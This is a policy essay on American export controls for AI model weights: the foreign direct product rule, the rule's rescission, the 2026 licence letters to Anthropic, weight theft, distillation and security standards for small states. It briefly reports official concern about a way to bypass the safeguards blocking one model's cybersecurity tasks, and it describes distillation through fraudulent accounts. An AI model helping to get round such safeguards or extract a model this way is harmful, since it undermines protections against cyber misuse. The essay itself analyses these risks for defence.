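BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the entry to foreign models. The rule treated a data centre as a factory, the chips as its main components and the weights as its product. The weights were therefore under American jurisdiction if the chips were.

Under this rule, an Indonesian company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Jakarta would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Bangkok, and BIS would normally have refused it. Fine-tuning the model later on Chinese chips would not have removed the licence requirement. The rule would therefore have applied to models made by companies in states with no export controls of their own, but BIS would have had to enforce it without being able to see the weights being transferred.

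BIS also added a warning for cloud providers, mainly about customers that were American subsidiaries of foreign companies. As Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains, a provider in the United States might train a model for such a subsidiary and hand over the weights. This is not yet an export, but the subsidiary can send the file to its parent within minutes. BIS therefore told providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. A provider that ignored the risk could be liable for aiding a violation.

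This was a sensible place for a check, because a training run of this size is hard to hide from the company supplying the computers. But that company had to rely on the customer's answer, and a customer planning to break the rule had an incentive to lie.

### Removal without enforcement

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also covered entry 4E091, the control on model weights. The text of the entry stayed in the regulations, however, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that the administration could start enforcing it again without writing a new rule or giving notice. In May 2026, GAO, the audit office of Congress, had concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the administration should have submitted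 to Congress.

The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty. Holland & Knight report that it removed the entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception. According to The Vanguard USA, the new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced".

### The letters to Anthropic

The administration had meanwhile controlled two models by letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the order covered foreigners "wherever located", so it included Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick gave no reason. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable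 from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It called the order disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review.

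The letters went much further than entry 4E091, which had not covered online access or most staff. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. He may have chosen not to use 4E091, which was still in the regulations, because it would not have stopped foreigners from using the models online.

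The episode suggests that a government can cut off access to a model within hours if one company controls the servers. It also shows that improvising can lead to mistakes. The 2025 rule exempted most employees from the start, but the 2026 letter covered them and had to be corrected two weeks later.

### What remains after November 2026

The United States has not introduced a general replacement for the weights control. The closest measure is a condition on chips licensed for China under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to National Law Review, cloud companies receiving these chips had to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The promise covers only those chips, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the most advanced licensed version.

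Congress has been concentrating on hardware. In early December 2026 three bills were close to being added to the annual defence legislation, and The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* describes them as covering chips and chipmaking equipment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the next Congress will consider safety rules for advanced models, which could include security duties but would not be export controls. California already has such a law in its frontier AI act of 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

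### A terabyte in thirteen minutes

A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second sends that file in a little over 13 minutes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte halves the time, usually with some loss of model quality. The table compares this file with a shipment of chips.

| | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Requires one of the world's few advanced factories | Anyone with access can copy the file in minutes |
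| Detection | Customs can open a crate and inspectors can count servers | The holder's logs may show the transfer, but nothing is missing |
| Recall after transfer | Difficult, but inspectors can trace and seize chips | Practically impossible once someone has a private copy |
| Number of holders | Many buyers, resellers and data centres | A few developers and hosts, or anyone if the weights are published |
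| Loss of value | Companies commonly write servers off over five or six years | Open models may catch up within a year |

Two companies lost control of model weights even though they had chosen who could have them, much as a licensing office would. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral put a compressed copy of a Mistral model online.

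Weights are easier to control than chips in one respect, because few organisations hold the most valuable ones. In 2025 the United States had 59 notable model releases, China had 35 and no other country had more than eight, according to Stanford figures in National Law Review. Far fewer of these would have reached 10^26 operations. An authority might have to supervise only a handful of companies, whereas chips pass through many traders it does not know of.

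The holder can also slow a theft by limiting the connection out of its weight storage. At 100 million bits a second, copying the terabyte takes about 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit need not affect customers, because their answers are short texts that can leave by another route. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. Such limits don't help against someone with permission to carry a drive out of the building.

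### How long a control could delay access

Even if a control kept a closed model's weights entirely within the approved group, other users would get similar abilities once an open model caught up. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. According to National Law Review, which reports both findings, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, may have been closer still.

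A perfect control would therefore have delayed access to general abilities by roughly six to eight months in mid-2026. The estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different models, and a benchmark average can hide a larger gap in one dangerous skill. Open developers may have little reason to pursue some dangerous skills, or may withhold a model that has them. The delay could also grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights or could no longer get enough chips.

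Distillation can shorten the delay without anyone stealing the weights. A developer collects the answers of a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek's own larger models had helped to produce. The student solved 73 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition for school pupils, compared with 80 per cent for DeepSeek's much larger R1. DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide, so a rival distilling a closed model would probably get a weaker student.

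In February 2026 Anthropic said that three rival Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens. Training a student model with 500 billion active parameters on them once would take about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.05 per cent of the threshold. If the student model was already well trained, the forty servers could do this in four or five days.

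Entry 4E091 would not have stopped this distillation. The teacher model's answers were not weights, the fine-tuning was well within the allowance, and the computation that produced the answers probably counted as preparing data. A developer can instead limit distillation by controlling access to the model, checking customers' identities and looking for accounts that ask unusually many systematic questions.

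By contrast, someone who steals the weights of a new model gets all its abilities at once, including any that the developer has blocked for customers. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights. They judged that protection against the most capable states would take years and need help from national security agencies. A licence requirement cannot stop an intelligence service from breaking into the network that holds the weights, so without good security a control might not cause even a six-month delay.

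### Whether to control weights, chips or both

The argument for controlling weights is that a single transfer carries so much value. The file contains the result of months of computation on tens of thousands of chips, and the recipient needs very few chips to use it. Two servers with eight H100s each have a total of 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run the trillion-parameter model. A hacking group could do a lot of damage with those two servers. Even a six-month delay could be valuable if software companies used the time to repair flaws that the model can find.

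One objection to the control is that developers already guard their weights because their business depends on them, and that licensing would impose costs on honest companies while thieves ignored it. BIS itself said that developers held the most advanced closed weights closely. The objection is strong against licensing alone but weaker against compulsory security standards, because a company mostly weighs its own losses from a theft and may spend too little to prevent harm to everyone else.

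One advantage of controlling only chips is that officials can count them. Training a new model at the threshold takes thousands of chips for months, as does serving millions of customers. Chip controls therefore slow a rival's whole AI industry, including developers who would otherwise train their own models or distil someone else's. They also avoid the legal difficulty of treating a file of numbers as an export and the argument over whether publishing code is protected speech.

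But a supplier can't prevent every country from having two servers, so chip controls are a poor way to keep one dangerous model from a small group. A weights control would help most in that case. Because the two policies address different risks, a government with few staff should begin with chip controls unless a company on its territory holds weights that others would want to steal.

One argument for not controlling open publication is that controls would not work. Chinese developers publish strong models, and a small state that banned its own companies from doing the same would mostly hurt those companies. Open weights also let researchers and governments examine a model without the developer's permission, and let users run it without fear that a foreign government will switch it off, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

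Critics can reply that publication is the most complete transfer possible and cannot be undone. Under entry 4E091, the US would normally have refused an American company a licence to send its best weights to one carefully checked hospital in Brazil, yet the company could have published them for everyone. This is hard to defend on security grounds if the model can help someone build a weapon.

It is probably better to leave published model weights out of export control and regulate the decision to publish separately, because a licensing office has nothing useful to decide once the weights are public. A safety law can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, whether the first user is at home or abroad.

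### A weights control for a state starting from nothing

Most states without an export control system have no company that trains models near 10^26 operations. They are more likely to have a data centre that stores a foreign developer's weights so that local customers get faster answers. The government should therefore first ask the operators of large data centres whose model weights they store. If they store none, it can put the definition into law and leave the rest until a developer or host arrives.

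The definition should name the values learned in training and cover compressed and fine-tuned copies, or a company could escape the control with a minor change. The government could copy the American threshold of 10^26 operations and add a power to list a model below it if tests show a dangerous ability. Officials should also be able to remove models after comparing them directly with the best open ones, which would avoid the flaw in the American note. They would need to review the list at least every six months, because open models catch up in about that time.

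The developer should have to register before it starts a training run above the threshold. Officials then need only its name, the planned number of operations and where it will store the weights. Cloud providers should report customers that rent enough computing power for such a run and ask them where the trained weights will go. This builds on the US warning of 2025 but adds a duty to tell the authorities, who can later check the customer's answer.

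Security standards would probably do more than licences. The authority could require developers and hosts to:

- encrypt stored weights and keep the number of copies small;
- limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them;
- make two people approve any copy;
- keep tamper-proof access logs;
- report a suspected theft within a day or so.

A small ministry can't test these defences itself. It could hire an independent security firm or accept an audit that the developer's home government trusts, though it should see the full audit report. The standard should also depend on what the model can do, since a bank's customer-service model does not need protection against a foreign intelligence service.

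Staff access is better controlled by job than by nationality. Few employees need to copy the weights, even at a company where hundreds use the model every day. The authority could approve the developer's list of people allowed to copy them and require background checks for everyone on it. A rule based on nationality would miss a disloyal citizen and, as the June letter showed, could stop a company's own engineers from working. It would be especially harmful in a country that has to recruit most of its AI specialists abroad.

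The state could follow the British approach to cloud storage and require a licence to store weights abroad only when someone abroad can open or copy them. If a backup is encrypted and the keys stay in the country, the developer could just notify the authority. Running the model abroad is riskier because the chips normally have to work on decrypted weights, so the licence should name the facility and the staff who can access the servers. The authority should also find out whether the foreign government can order the host to hand over the weights.

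A state that hosts foreign weights has the opposite problem, since the developer's government may impose its own conditions. The host state can support those conditions by making it an offence to copy the weights without the developer's permission. Local police could then act against a data centre employee who stole the weights, and the developer could give the police its logs as evidence without waiting for its own government to agree.
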